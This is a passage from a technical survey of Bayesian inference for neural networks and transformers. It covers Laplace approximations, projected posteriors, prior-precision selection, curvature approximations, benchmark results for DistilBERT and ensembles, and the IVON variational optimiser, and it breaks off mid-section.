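The Laplace approximation is applied after training, so weight noise cannot disrupt training as it can in variational inference. With a full covariance matrix, it also keeps the correlations between weights that a mean-field posterior omits, and it solves the sum-of-weights example exactly. But unlike the model in that example, a transformer is nonlinear in its weights, and its training rarely ends at a minimum.

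### Why sampled weights underfit

One example is a network that only multiplies two weights, f = w₁w₂. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the training data are a single observation of the value 1 with noise variance 0.01. Training ends near (1, 1). The exact MAP estimate is about (0.995, 0.995) because the prior pulls the weights slightly towards zero. Every other pair on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, such as (2, 0.5) or (4, 0.25), fits the observation as well as (1, 1) does.

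At (1, 1) the derivative of f with respect to each weight is 1, so the data contribute 100 to every entry of the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN). Raising both weights together meets a total curvature of 201, which gives a variance of 1/201. Raising one weight and lowering the other, the direction (1, −1), meets no curvature from the data at all, and the Gaussian keeps the full prior variance there. Its samples therefore include points (1 + t, 1 − t) with large t, where the network predicts

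(1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t²

The GGN uses only first derivatives of the network, so it misses the t² term. The error always has the same sign, so averaging over samples does not cancel it. The vector (1, −1) has length √2, so unit variance in its direction gives t a variance of 1/2, and the average prediction is about 0.5 instead of 1. On average, the samples lose 37.5 nats of log-likelihood on a single observation. The exact Hessian at the MAP estimate would do better, with an average prediction of about 0.74, but it would still underfit badly. Repeating the same observation would not help, because it narrows the approximation only in the direction where it is already narrow.

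Linearised Laplace replaces the network with its first-order expansion, 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1). At (1 + t, 1 − t), it predicts exactly 1 for every t. The remaining noise adds about 0.5 nats to the loss, as in the exact solution of the sum example. The GGN is the exact curvature of the linearised network, so the Gaussian and the predictions are now based on the same model.

The example is a special case of one that Roy, Miani and colleagues give in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), where they try to explain why adding a second approximation, linearisation, should improve on the first. They split each weight sample into a part that leaves the linearised network's predictions on the training data unchanged and a part that changes them. The first part does change the real network's predictions, and its variance comes entirely from the prior. They found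 that sampled Laplace underfit less as they gave a network of fixed size more training data, which leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move without changing the linearised training predictions.

The size of the error also depends on which of the equivalent solutions training finds. At (a, 1/a), the average prediction from the flat direction is 1 − 1/(a² + 1/a²). That is 0.5 at (1, 1) but 0.99 at (10, 0.1), although both networks compute the same function. Weight decay pushes training toward the balanced solution, (1, 1), where the error is largest.

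Attention has the same structure, with the query and key matrices in place of the two numbers. If we change W_Q to W_Q(I + A) and W_K to W_K(I − Aᵀ), for any square matrix A, the product becomes

W_Q (I + A)(I − A) W_Kᵀ = W_Q (I − A²) W_Kᵀ

Moving the weights in any of these directions leaves the network's outputs unchanged to first order, so the data's GGN is zero along them. Sampling a transformer's weights from a full Laplace posterior should therefore disturb every attention head in this way unless the prior is narrow.

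### Following the curve

Many short steps can closely follow the curve of good solutions even when one long step leaves it. At any point (w₁, w₂) of the example, the flat direction is (w₁, −w₂), and a step of relative size s along it multiplies the prediction by 1 − s². One step of 0.5 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.75. Ten steps of 0.05, with the direction recomputed after each, lower it only to 0.975, and a hundred steps of 0.005 lower it only to 0.9975.

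Roy and colleagues built a sampler on this idea, a random walk that recomputes the GGN as it goes. The version they tested, Laplace diffusion, moves only in directions that change the training predictions. They compared it with ordinary Laplace on two networks that are not transformers, a LeNet with 44,000 weights and a ResNet with 270,000, using the same prior precision for all methods.

| Dataset and metric | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
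|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, NLL | 3.81 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Sampled Laplace performed at or near chance on the first two datasets. Roy and colleagues had to raise the prior precision on CIFAR-10 to get usable samples, and this improved its performance there. They note that raising the precision shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost nothing, which defeats the purpose of the method.

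Linearised Laplace was also less accurate than the diffusion. Linearising keeps the average logits correct, but when the logits vary a lot between samples, averaging the softmax outputs can still change which of several classes has the highest probability. The table has no column for the plain trained network, so it doesn't show whether the diffusion improved on that network.

The published calibration results are not usable. On MNIST, the diffusion has 98.7% accuracy and 98.8% average confidence, so its ECE can be at most 0.025, but the reported value is 0.137. The reported NLL on Fashion-MNIST, which is missing from the table above, is 0.001. It must be at least 0.065, because 9.4% of the images are misclassified and a wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most one half. The accuracies don't have these problems, and they support the underfitting explanation well.

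### Keeping only the flat directions

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, instead use a projected posterior that has noise only in the weight directions that leave the linearised training predictions unchanged. Those predictions therefore have zero variance, and samples can disagree only on inputs whose predictions the training data did not determine.

1. Draw independent Gaussian noise for every weight.
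2. Take a batch of training examples and remove the part of the noise that would change the linearised predictions on that batch.
3. Do the same for every other batch, and cycle through all of them several times, because fixing one batch can partly undo another.
4. Add the remaining noise to the trained weights.

Removing the unwanted part all at once would require inverting a matrix with a row for every output of every training example. Removing it batch by batch requires inverting only small matrices, and drawing a sample takes about as much compute as training for the same number of passes through the data.

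The guarantee holds only for the linearised network. In the two-weight example, the noise that remains after the projection lies entirely along (1, −1), the direction in which the real network underfits.

On LeNet and ResNet image classifiers, the projected posterior had almost exactly the same test accuracy and NLL as the MAP network, so it neither underfit nor improved predictions on familiar inputs. It was better at recognising unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 0.714 to 0.861, but for one trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose only from 0.874 to 0.881.

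Their one transformer was a Swin, a vision transformer with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet. With about a million images and 1,000 classes, the training set has about a billion outputs. Holding all of them fixed would probably leave no freedom beyond exact symmetries. Miani and colleagues instead held only the loss on each image fixed to first order, which is one constraint per image. (Fadel and colleagues later used the same constraint in VIKING.)

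| Metric, Swin on ImageNet | MAP | Loss-projected posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Average confidence | 62.6% | 61.8% |
| NLL | 1.358 | 1.427 |
| ECE | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar scenes | 0.751 | 0.756 |

ECE improved, but accuracy and NLL got worse. The MAP network was underconfident by ten percentage points on average, and the Bayesian version by almost as much (9.8 points). The comparison omits the obvious first remedy, a temperature below 1. The results also have no error bars. The experiment shows that the method can run on a transformer of this size, but it is only weak evidence that the method improves one.

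The projected posterior is also designed for data with little noise. Miani and colleagues count any departure from the point estimate on the training data as underfitting, and they prove that even linearised Laplace with the full GGN has positive variance on that data. But when the data is noisy, the exact posterior also has positive variance on it, as the sum example showed. They leave open the noisy case, which includes language modelling, where several next words are usually possible.

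Søren Hauberg, a co-author of both papers, said in a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark in August 2026 that the diffusion took too much computation to be worth using, and that his group did not recommend its own methods at the time.

### Normalisation layers remove the minimum

Even with linearisation, the derivation of the Laplace approximation assumes that the Gaussian is centred on a minimum of the loss. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz et al., 2022) shows that a network with normalisation layers has no such minimum when it is trained with weight decay.

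Layer normalisation rescales its input to a fixed variance, so multiplying certain weights by a positive number k doesn't change the network's output or its fit to the data. But the weight-decay penalty on those weights is proportional to k², so shrinking k always lowers the total loss. Since the normalisation would divide by zero at k = 0, no value of k minimises the loss.

The architecture determines which weights can be rescaled without changing the output. Some transformers normalise before every layer and once more before the output, and have separate input and output embeddings. In these models, each layer adds its result to a running sum, which is normalised before it is used by any later layer or the output. Multiplying the input embeddings, the attention output matrices, the second feed-forward matrices and their biases by the same positive factor therefore has no effect on the output.

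In practice, training stops at some particular k. The gradient of the data term is perpendicular to the normalised weights, so each gradient step makes them slightly longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. The balance depends on the learning rate, batch size and weight decay strength, none of which should influence how certain the model is about its predictions.

They influence the Laplace approximation anyway. Suppose that at k = 1 the prediction has derivative j along one weight direction and the loss has curvature h there. At scale k the derivative is j/k and the curvature is h/k². With prior precision τ, the variance of the linearised prediction is

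(j/k)² / (h/k² + τ) = j² / (h + τk²)

If j, h and τ are all 1, the variance is 0.99 at k = 0.1, 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.0099 at k = 10. These three networks make identical predictions, but the variance used for their error bars differs by up to a factor of 100.

Making τ proportional to 1/k² would fix this, because τk² would then no longer depend on the scale. Antorán and colleagues prove that τ scales this way automatically when each normalised group of weights has its own prior precision and the precisions are chosen by the method described next. A single precision for the whole network cannot adjust in this way, because it also has to suit the weights that are not normalised.

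### Choosing the prior precision away from a minimum

The prior precision controls the width of the Gaussian in every direction that the data leave flat, so the results depend heavily on it. One can tune it on held-out data or choose the value under which the training data are most probable, which means maximising the evidence p(D). The Laplace approximation gives a formula for the evidence. With one precision τ for all weights, and h_i for the eigenvalues of the GGN without the prior,

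ln p(D) ≈ −½ ( τ‖w‖² + Σ_i ln(1 + h_i/τ) ) + constant

Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ = γ/‖w‖², where γ = Σ_i h_i/(h_i + τ)

Here γ is roughly the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights more than the prior does. The chosen prior variance, 1/τ, is therefore the squared length of the weights divided by γ.

This rule is sensible only if *w* is a minimum, where weight decay has removed whatever the data don't need. If training stops earlier, parts of the random initialisation may remain in the weights. Suppose the data determine 100 directions and the squared length of *w* at the minimum is 100, so that τ = 1. If the remains of the initialisation raise the squared length to 1,000, the rule gives τ = 0.1, and the prior variance is ten times too large. On a toy regression problem, Antorán and colleagues got error bars wider than the overall spread of the targets.

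Longer training does not reliably fix the problem. In one comparison, the predictions from the standard procedure and a corrected one moved further apart as training went on, in networks with and without normalisation.

Their correction uses the linearised network's own loss, which is convex in the weights and has a minimum even when the real network's loss does not. They alternate between finding this minimum and updating τ, taking the length in the formula from the new minimum. The predictions stay centred on the trained network, so its accuracy does not suffer. The correction also lets a modeller train with or without weight decay, stop whenever validation results look best, and choose the prior for the error bars afterwards.

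For the projected posterior, the same derivation gives a best precision of r/‖w‖², where r is the number of directions that change the training predictions. Miani and colleagues print the reciprocal, ‖w‖²/r. If their code follows the printed formula, the noise could be much too wide, which might explain why the loss-projected posterior reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5%.

### A test on a small transformer

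Antorán and colleagues tested both repairs on a transformer with 45,900 weights, two layers and two attention heads per layer. It classified MNIST digits presented as sets of points, with the number of tokens varying from digit to digit. The network was small enough for them to compute the full curvature matrix, so a crude approximation of it could not affect the results. All versions used the same trained network and had the same average logits, and differed only in their error bars. The table also includes their small ResNet, which classified ordinary MNIST images.

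| How the prior precision was chosen | NLL, transformer | NLL, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evidence, one precision | 0.310 | 0.252 |
| Standard evidence, one per layer | 0.162 | 0.236 |
| Corrected evidence, one precision | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| Corrected evidence, one per layer | 0.162 | 0.016 |

The standard procedure nearly doubled the transformer's NLL, and either repair alone reversed the increase. On the ResNet, almost all of the improvement came from correcting the evidence. Over five training runs, the transformer's standard error was 0.060 in the first row and 0.042 in the others, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

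Oddly, three different procedures gave the transformer the same score of 0.162, with the same standard error. Perhaps all three chose such a high prior precision that the model's error bars practically vanished, in which case 0.162 is the plain trained network's score. The experiment shows that a bad prior precision can ruin linearised Laplace on a transformer, but it doesn't show that a good one improves on ordinary training, because the published table does not include the plain network.

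### Cheaper curvature

That transformer was close to the largest for which an exact calculation was possible. Its curvature matrix has 2.1 billion entries and took up 15.7 gigabytes on a single GPU. Storage grows with the square of the number of weights, and the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube. The curvature matrix for a single feed-forward matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a common size in small language models, would have 5.6 trillion entries.

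The diagonal approximation stores 2.4 million numbers for the same matrix. The Kronecker factorisation stores about 10 million, in one factor for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. Its usual implementation ignores all correlations between layers.

Ignoring correlations between weights can hide the underfitting or make predictions worse. In the two-weight example, the diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/101. Sampled predictions are then correct on average, because the average of a product of independent weights is the product of their averages. This happens to hide the underfitting, but it also doubles the variance of the prediction. The damage is much greater with many weights. In a linear model, a diagonal Laplace approximation has the same variances as the best mean-field posterior, so it fails on the sum-of-weights example in the same way. Linearising cannot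 help because that model is already linear.

Miani and colleagues made a direct comparison on a Visual Attention Network with 4 million weights, which uses large convolutions instead of a transformer's self-attention. They trained it on photographs of celebrities, leaving out some types of face, and tested whether they could identify those faces from its uncertainty.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, low-rank Laplace | AUROC, diagonal Laplace |
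|---|---|---|
| Bald people | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| People with glasses | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| People with moustaches | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Food | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The low-rank version keeps the strongest correlations across the whole network. Without correlations, linearised Laplace was close to chance on the faces. Both versions used the same trained network, so the difference must come from the covariance.

Last-layer Laplace keeps the correlations between the final layer's weights but treats all earlier weights as certain. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to a vector that resembles those of familiar inputs, the final layer's uncertainty won't reflect that the input is unfamiliar. The method's memory and compute requirements are also small only when there are few classes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768 has 38 million weights in its last layer, and their full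 covariance would need more than a thousand trillion entries. Even in Kronecker form, the factor for the outputs alone has 2.5 billion entries.

One can also draw samples without building the matrix. In a linear model, one can get a posterior sample by using stochastic gradient descent to solve an ordinary regression problem with suitable random noise added. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, used this approach to apply linearised Laplace to a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights on ImageNet. To his knowledge, it was the first Bayesian inference at that scale that did not assume some independence between weights. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, but there is no obvious obstacle to using the approach on a transformer other than the computation required.

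### What can explain the 2021 result

Cinquin and colleagues used linearised predictions throughout, so the underfitting of sampled weights cannot explain why Laplace scored below maximum-likelihood training on all four of their tasks.

A poor prior precision or a crude covariance could have hurt the scores only through the error bars. The Laplace variants had nearly identical tagging scores, which already suggested that the problem was the MAP network at the centre of the approximation rather than the error bars. A simple test, based on the correction by Antorán and colleagues, is to linearise around the maximum-likelihood network instead and choose the prior precision afterwards. The average logits would then match the baseline's, so any remaining gap in the scores would have to come from the error bars.

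A crude approximation of the curvature better explains why Laplace brought no benefit, particularly on unfamiliar images. The 2021 study used a diagonal covariance when it treated all the weights as uncertain, and this was the version that did so poorly on the celebrity photographs.

The form of the predictions also limited what Laplace could gain. For two classes, averaging over a Gaussian logit with mean m and variance v gives approximately the probability that belongs to a logit of

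m / √(1 + πv/8)

In effect, each input gets its own temperature, which is never below 1. With m = 3, the predicted probability is 0.95 at v = 0 and 0.79 at v = 10. Linearised Laplace can therefore correct overconfidence, but it makes underconfidence worse. The networks of 2021 were already well calibrated on the two classification tasks, so even perfect error bars could have removed little overconfidence on ordinary test data.

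## A pretrained text model under distribution shift: where mean-field inference won on accuracy

The transformers in the 2021 experiments were tiny and started from random weights, but in practice most people fine-tune a model already pretrained on a large amount of text. Seligmann and colleagues compared Bayesian methods for fine-tuning DistilBERT, a compressed version of the text model BERT with about 66 million weights. Mean-field variational inference, the worst method in the 2021 experiments, had the highest accuracy.

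The two text tasks come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real use. CivilComments has 448,000 online comments, which the model classifies as toxic or not. The main score is the model's lowest accuracy on any group of comments, where groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. All these groups occur in the training data, though some are rare. Amazon has about 540,000 product reviews, and the model predicts the star ratings given by reviewers who are absent from the training data. The main score here is the 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy.

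### Which weights were random

| Method | Random weights | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Last layers | Independent Gaussians |
| Rank-1 VI | Last layers | Gaussians over two vectors per layer |
| iVON | Last layers | Independent Gaussians, trained with a different optimiser |
| Laplace | Last layer | Gaussian, diagonal on CivilComments and Kronecker-factorised on Amazon |
| SWAG | All | Gaussian fitted to snapshots from training |
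| Monte Carlo dropout | All layers with dropout | Random units set to zero |
| Deep ensemble | None | Four or five separately fine-tuned networks |

The variational methods left nearly all of DistilBERT deterministic. Its classification head has two linear layers, which hold about 1% of the weights at the model's usual width of 768.

Rank-1 VI keeps an ordinary trained matrix and multiplies each entry W_ij by r_i s_j, where only the vectors r and s are random. A 768 by 768 matrix needs 1,536 random numbers instead of 589,824. Each random number scales a whole row or column, so the weights in that row or column vary together. The vectors can also follow a mixture of several Gaussians, which makes the method a little like an ensemble.

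SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves copies of the weights at intervals late in training and fits a Gaussian to them. The mean is the average of the copies, and the covariance is the average of two matrices, a diagonal one containing each weight's variance across the copies and a low-rank one describing how the weights varied together. The method relies on the assumption that gradient descent is by then moving around a good solution, so that the spread of the copies resembles the posterior. On CivilComments, Seligmann and colleagues trained for only three epochs and took ten copies during the last two, so part of the spread may be there because the model was still learning.

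### Signed calibration error

Alongside the expected calibration error (ECE), Seligmann and colleagues report its signed version, which is negative for an overconfident model. Without the absolute values, the bins cancel out and leave a simple difference:

signed ECE = accuracy − average confidence

Signed calibration error can't replace the ordinary calibration error, because it is zero for a model that is overconfident on some inputs and equally underconfident on others. Here the two nearly always had the same magnitude, so each model erred in the same direction on almost all its predictions.

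### Accuracy and calibration on the two tasks

On CivilComments, the overall ECE matches the size of the signed value to within 0.001, so the table gives only the latter.

| CivilComments | Accuracy, worst group | ECE, worst group | Signed ECE, worst group | NLL, worst group | Accuracy, all | Signed ECE, all | NLL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 42.0% | 0.353 | −0.353 | 1.46 | 91.6% | −0.012 | 0.207 |
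| Bayes by Backprop | 53.7% | 0.362 | −0.361 | 2.19 | 91.8% | −0.056 | 0.333 |
| Rank-1 VI | 54.0% | 0.373 | −0.373 | 2.07 | 91.7% | −0.060 | 0.319 |
| iVON | 48.0% | 0.421 | −0.421 | 2.20 | 91.9% | −0.054 | 0.299 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4% | 0.348 | −0.347 | 1.44 | 91.6% | −0.011 | 0.207 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | 0.197 | −0.184 | 0.87 | 87.7% | +0.152 | 0.396 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% | 0.417 | −0.417 | 1.39 | 91.8% | +0.006 | 0.204 |
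| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 0.349 | −0.349 | 1.42 | 91.6% | −0.010 | 0.204 |

| Amazon, new reviewers | Accuracy, 10th percentile | Accuracy, all | ECE | Signed ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 45.3% | 65.5% | 0.067 | −0.067 | 0.815 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 52.7% | 69.5% | 0.154 | −0.154 | 0.898 |
| Rank-1 VI | 52.7% | 69.5% | 0.173 | −0.173 | 0.923 |
| iVON | 45.8% | 66.1% | 0.053 | −0.053 | 0.794 |
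| Last-layer Laplace | 45.5% | 65.4% | 0.067 | −0.067 | 0.816 |
| SWAG | 43.6% | 63.9% | 0.032 | +0.031 | 0.840 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 44.7% | 65.7% | 0.020 | −0.019 | 0.789 |
| Deep ensemble | 45.3% | 65.9% | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0.800 |

Bayes by Backprop and Rank-1 VI had the highest main scores on both tasks, beating MAP by about 12 points on CivilComments and 7 on Amazon. But their NLL was worse than MAP's on both tasks, and Bayes by Backprop was more than twice as overconfident as MAP on Amazon.

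Last-layer Laplace is almost indistinguishable from MAP in every column. Seligmann and colleagues tuned its prior precision automatically, which may have made the Gaussian too narrow to have any effect.

### Did averaging over weights produce the accuracy gain?

Bayes by Backprop raised confidence, although averaging over plausible weights should lower it, especially on unfamiliar inputs. On the worst group of comments, its average confidence was 90% and its accuracy 54%. On Amazon, accuracy also rose on reviewers from the training data, from 67.8% to 73.0%, so the gain was not specific to the shift. Guo and colleagues saw accuracy and overconfidence rise together when ordinary networks trained for longer, so the variational models may simply have fitted the data more closely than the MAP baseline did.

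Seligmann and colleagues considered a related explanation, that MAP was more strongly regularised. Reducing its weight decay on CivilComments raised accuracy, but not to the level of Bayes by Backprop. They also tried last-layer versions of SWAG and dropout on Amazon. These stayed close to MAP, so confining the noise to the last layer doesn't explain the gain by itself. Numerical precision during training may also have differed, because the variational methods could not use faster mixed-precision arithmetic.

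The MAP baseline on CivilComments looks weak. Koh and colleagues reported 56.0% worst-group accuracy and 92.2% overall accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning of DistilBERT. Seligmann and colleagues, who describe their results as directly comparable with the benchmark's, got lower figures on both measures with Bayes by Backprop. Its 12-point gain is therefore only over their own MAP baseline, not the published one.

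The worst-group score depends on the probability threshold for flagging a comment as toxic, as well as on what the network has learned. The benchmark splits the comments about each identity into toxic and non-toxic groups, so a model that is right 92% of the time overall can score below 50% on one group. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, its accuracy is the share of them that the model flags, and lowering the threshold would raise it without any retraining. The dropout results fit this reading, since worst-group accuracy fell by 9 points while overall accuracy rose slightly.

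The difference in accuracy between iVON and Bayes by Backprop is also hard to interpret. Both fit independent Gaussians, so Seligmann and colleagues attribute iVON's lower accuracy to its natural-gradient training, which adapts each step to the shape of the distribution. But the priors alone could explain the difference, since iVON's had a standard deviation of 0.045 (a precision of 500) and Bayes by Backprop's had a standard deviation of 1.

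### What SWAG's calibration is worth

Seligmann and colleagues single out SWAG for its calibration. It roughly halved MAP's ECE on the worst group of comments, but it did so by lowering confidence everywhere. Average confidence, calculated by adding overconfidence to accuracy, fell from 93% with MAP to 73% with SWAG on all comments, and from 77% to 63% on the worst group. In both cases, SWAG moved average confidence about halfway to 50%, much as a high temperature would. As a result, SWAG was underconfident by 15 points on all comments, and its overall NLL nearly doubled.

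None of the methods gave useful probabilities on the worst group, where even SWAG's NLL of 0.87 was worse than the 0.69 that always predicting 50% would give.

On Amazon, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than SWAG, along with better accuracy and NLL. It was also the only Bayesian method in the table that clearly improved on MAP's calibration there without losing overall accuracy. The comparison includes no temperature-scaled MAP network, which might have done as well. Temperature scaling might also have helped Bayes by Backprop. That method was overconfident by 13 points on familiar reviewers and 15 on new ones, so a temperature fitted to the familiar reviewers should have removed most of the error on the new ones. This might not work under a larger shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), an earlier benchmark, found that as the shift grew, temperature scaling fell well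 behind methods that represent epistemic uncertainty.

### Why the ensembles gained so little

Deep ensembles had been the best method under shift on most metrics in the same benchmark. But on DistilBERT, an ensemble was hardly better than a single network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members ended up in the same region of weight space because they started from the same pretrained weights.

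Experiments on image models support this. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks and measured accuracy along the straight line in weight space between pairs of them. When both networks came from the same pretrained checkpoint, accuracy did not drop significantly anywhere on the line, so they lay in one basin of good solutions. On SUN-397, a dataset of scenes, an ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint reached 62.2% accuracy, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned from separately pretrained checkpoints reached 64.7%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.2 points. Using higher learning rates to push networks out of the shared basin made the ensemble worse, because the networks lost the benefits of pretraining.

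*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) likewise recommends getting ensemble diversity from pretraining. That is rarely practical for a large language model, since the developer would have to pretrain it several times. Ensembles of LoRA adapters, for instance, normally share one frozen model. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) concludes that fine-tuning methods should concentrate on the local structure around the pretrained solution, which a single Gaussian over the weights is meant to describe.

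A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, however. Seligmann and colleagues also fine-tuned convolutional networks from a single checkpoint, randomizing only the last layer, and ensembling those networks helped a great deal. On satellite images, an ensemble raised accuracy from 51.8% to 56.9% and lowered ECE from 0.353 to 0.128. They rule out too little training as the cause of the difference, because DistilBERT received 84,000 updates on CivilComments and one of the convolutional networks a similar 97,000. But the number of updates doesn't determine how far the weights move. The satellite network trained for 50 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.0001, and DistilBERT for three to five epochs at a tenth of that rate. The satellite network was also overconfident by 35 percentage points, which left far more for averaging to correct.

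Seligmann and colleagues caution that the failure of ensembles could be specific to DistilBERT, which both text tasks use. The claim that ensembles bring no benefit is also slightly too strong, because on Amazon an ensemble of five Bayes by Backprop models raised overall accuracy from 69.5% to 70.9% and lowered the NLL from 0.898 to 0.748, the best of any method they tried on that task.

### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

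If an ensemble covers several regions of weight space and a Gaussian describes the area around one solution, combining them should work better than either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues tested this on four datasets in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025). They trained each network 30 times from random weights, fitted a distribution around every solution, and built ensembles of up to 20 members. One network was a small BERT, with four layers and a width of 256, that learned to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset) without pretraining.

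| Network and number of members | NLL, plain ensemble | NLL, SWAG | NLL, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100, 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100, 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100, 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| BERT, SST-2, 1 | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.412 |
| BERT, SST-2, 5 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.393 |
| BERT, SST-2, 20 | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.388 |

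The weight distributions helped single convolutional networks but made large ensembles of them worse. With 20 members on CIFAR-100, ECE was 0.049 for the plain ensemble, 0.079 with SWAG and 0.082 with Laplace. One possible reason is that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each member's distribution separately, which made the individual networks better calibrated but can leave their average underconfident. Drawing more samples did not help. Shrinking the covariances almost always did, but it also makes the method more like a plain ensemble.

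Large Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs but made worse predictions on familiar ones. Jordahn and colleagues recommend plain ensembles when there is enough memory for many members, and consider last-layer methods worthwhile when there isn't. Last-layer Laplace changed almost nothing on the small BERT, as on DistilBERT.

### Pretraining and the number of random weights

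The small BERT is also relevant to the caution about architecture. An ensemble of five raised its accuracy from 81.8% to 83.2%, while an ensemble of five DistilBERT models gained 0.4 points on Amazon. Ensembles can therefore help a BERT-type transformer when the members start from different random weights. The comparison suggests that pretraining limited DistilBERT's gain, but does not prove it, because the datasets and model sizes also differ.

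Mean-field inference did badly on the same small BERT. With the later IVON optimiser and a distribution over all the network's weights, a single model reached only 65.5% accuracy, and its NLL was 0.578, compared with 0.412 for MAP. Jordahn and colleagues think more tuning would have helped. The result still resembles those from 2021, when the networks were also trained from scratch with every weight uncertain. DistilBERT was pretrained and only some of its weights were uncertain, and no experiment here varies one of these factors alone.

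Restricting the noise to the last layer of a pretrained network does not guarantee higher accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues also applied Bayes by Backprop to the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in an image had received. That layer has about 2.3 million weights, and the dataset has only 125,510 images. Accuracy on new experimental batches was 3.8%, against 8.3% for MAP, and neither narrower priors nor a weaker KL penalty closed the gap. Independent weights should underfit most in this situation, where there are far more of them than the data can determine. Yet the ECE fell from MAP's 0.262 to 0.045, and the NLL improved from 7.20 to 6.84, because MAP was so overconfident that its NLL was worse than the 7.04 of uniform guessing.

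## GPT-2 trained with a variational optimiser

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 models of up to 773 million weights from scratch, learning a mean and a variance for every weight. All reached slightly lower perplexity than models trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers. The posterior was mean-field, the same family that had failed on far smaller transformers in 2021, but the optimiser, IVON, was different. Other researchers have since used IVON on a small vision transformer and a small BERT, with mixed results.

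The result suggests that earlier failures came from optimisation rather than from the assumption of independent weights. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the poor record of variational methods to training dynamics and badly chosen settings.

### Why plain gradient steps are noisy

Bayes by Backprop treats the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each weight as ordinary parameters and takes gradient steps on both. Suppose that near its mean, one weight has a loss with slope g and curvature c. At the sampled value μ + σε the gradient is g + cσε, and the gradient for σ is this times ε:

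gε + cσε²

On average this equals cσ, the rate at which the expected loss rises as σ increases. The first term averages to zero, but on a single step it can be much larger than cσ. With g = 0.01, c = 1 and σ = 0.001, cσ is 0.001 and the first term is about 0.01, so it takes about 100 steps for the first term to average down to the size of cσ.

The means have a similar problem, because noise in every other weight also affects their gradients. In the sum-of-weights example, the gradient for each mean is 100 times the error in the sum. If each weight's distribution is as wide as the prior, the sum has a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in each gradient has a standard deviation of 100. Averaging over S samples per step divides this noise by √S, but each sample needs its own forward and backward pass.

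Step size is a separate difficulty. Moving a mean by 0.01 hardly matters if σ is 1, but it is ten standard deviations if σ is 0.001. Natural-gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes the distribution, which for a Gaussian multiplies the gradient of the mean by σ². *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) argues that people thought the variational objective was inferior because they had optimised it directly with standard deep-learning optimisers. Natural gradients had worked on ImageNet by 2019, but the method used there squared each training example's gradient separately, which roughly doubled the computation.

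### The IVON update

IVON stands for Improved Variational Online Newton. It minimises

λ E_q(average loss) + KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

which is minus the ELBO when λ equals the number of training examples N. For each weight it stores a mean m, a running gradient g and a running curvature h. One step goes as follows.

1. Sample w = m + σε for every weight, and compute the gradient ĝ of the average loss on a batch at w.
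2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ².
3. Update the running gradient, g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
4. Update the running curvature, h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Move the mean, m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), after correcting g for having started at zero.
6. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with precision λδ.

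The second step estimates curvature from an ordinary gradient. With slope g and curvature c as before, ĥ is gε/σ + cε², which averages to c. With the numbers above, a single estimate has noise of about 10 around a true curvature of 1. IVON therefore averages the estimates over roughly the last 100,000 steps (β₂ = 0.99999), which reduces the noise to about 0.02.

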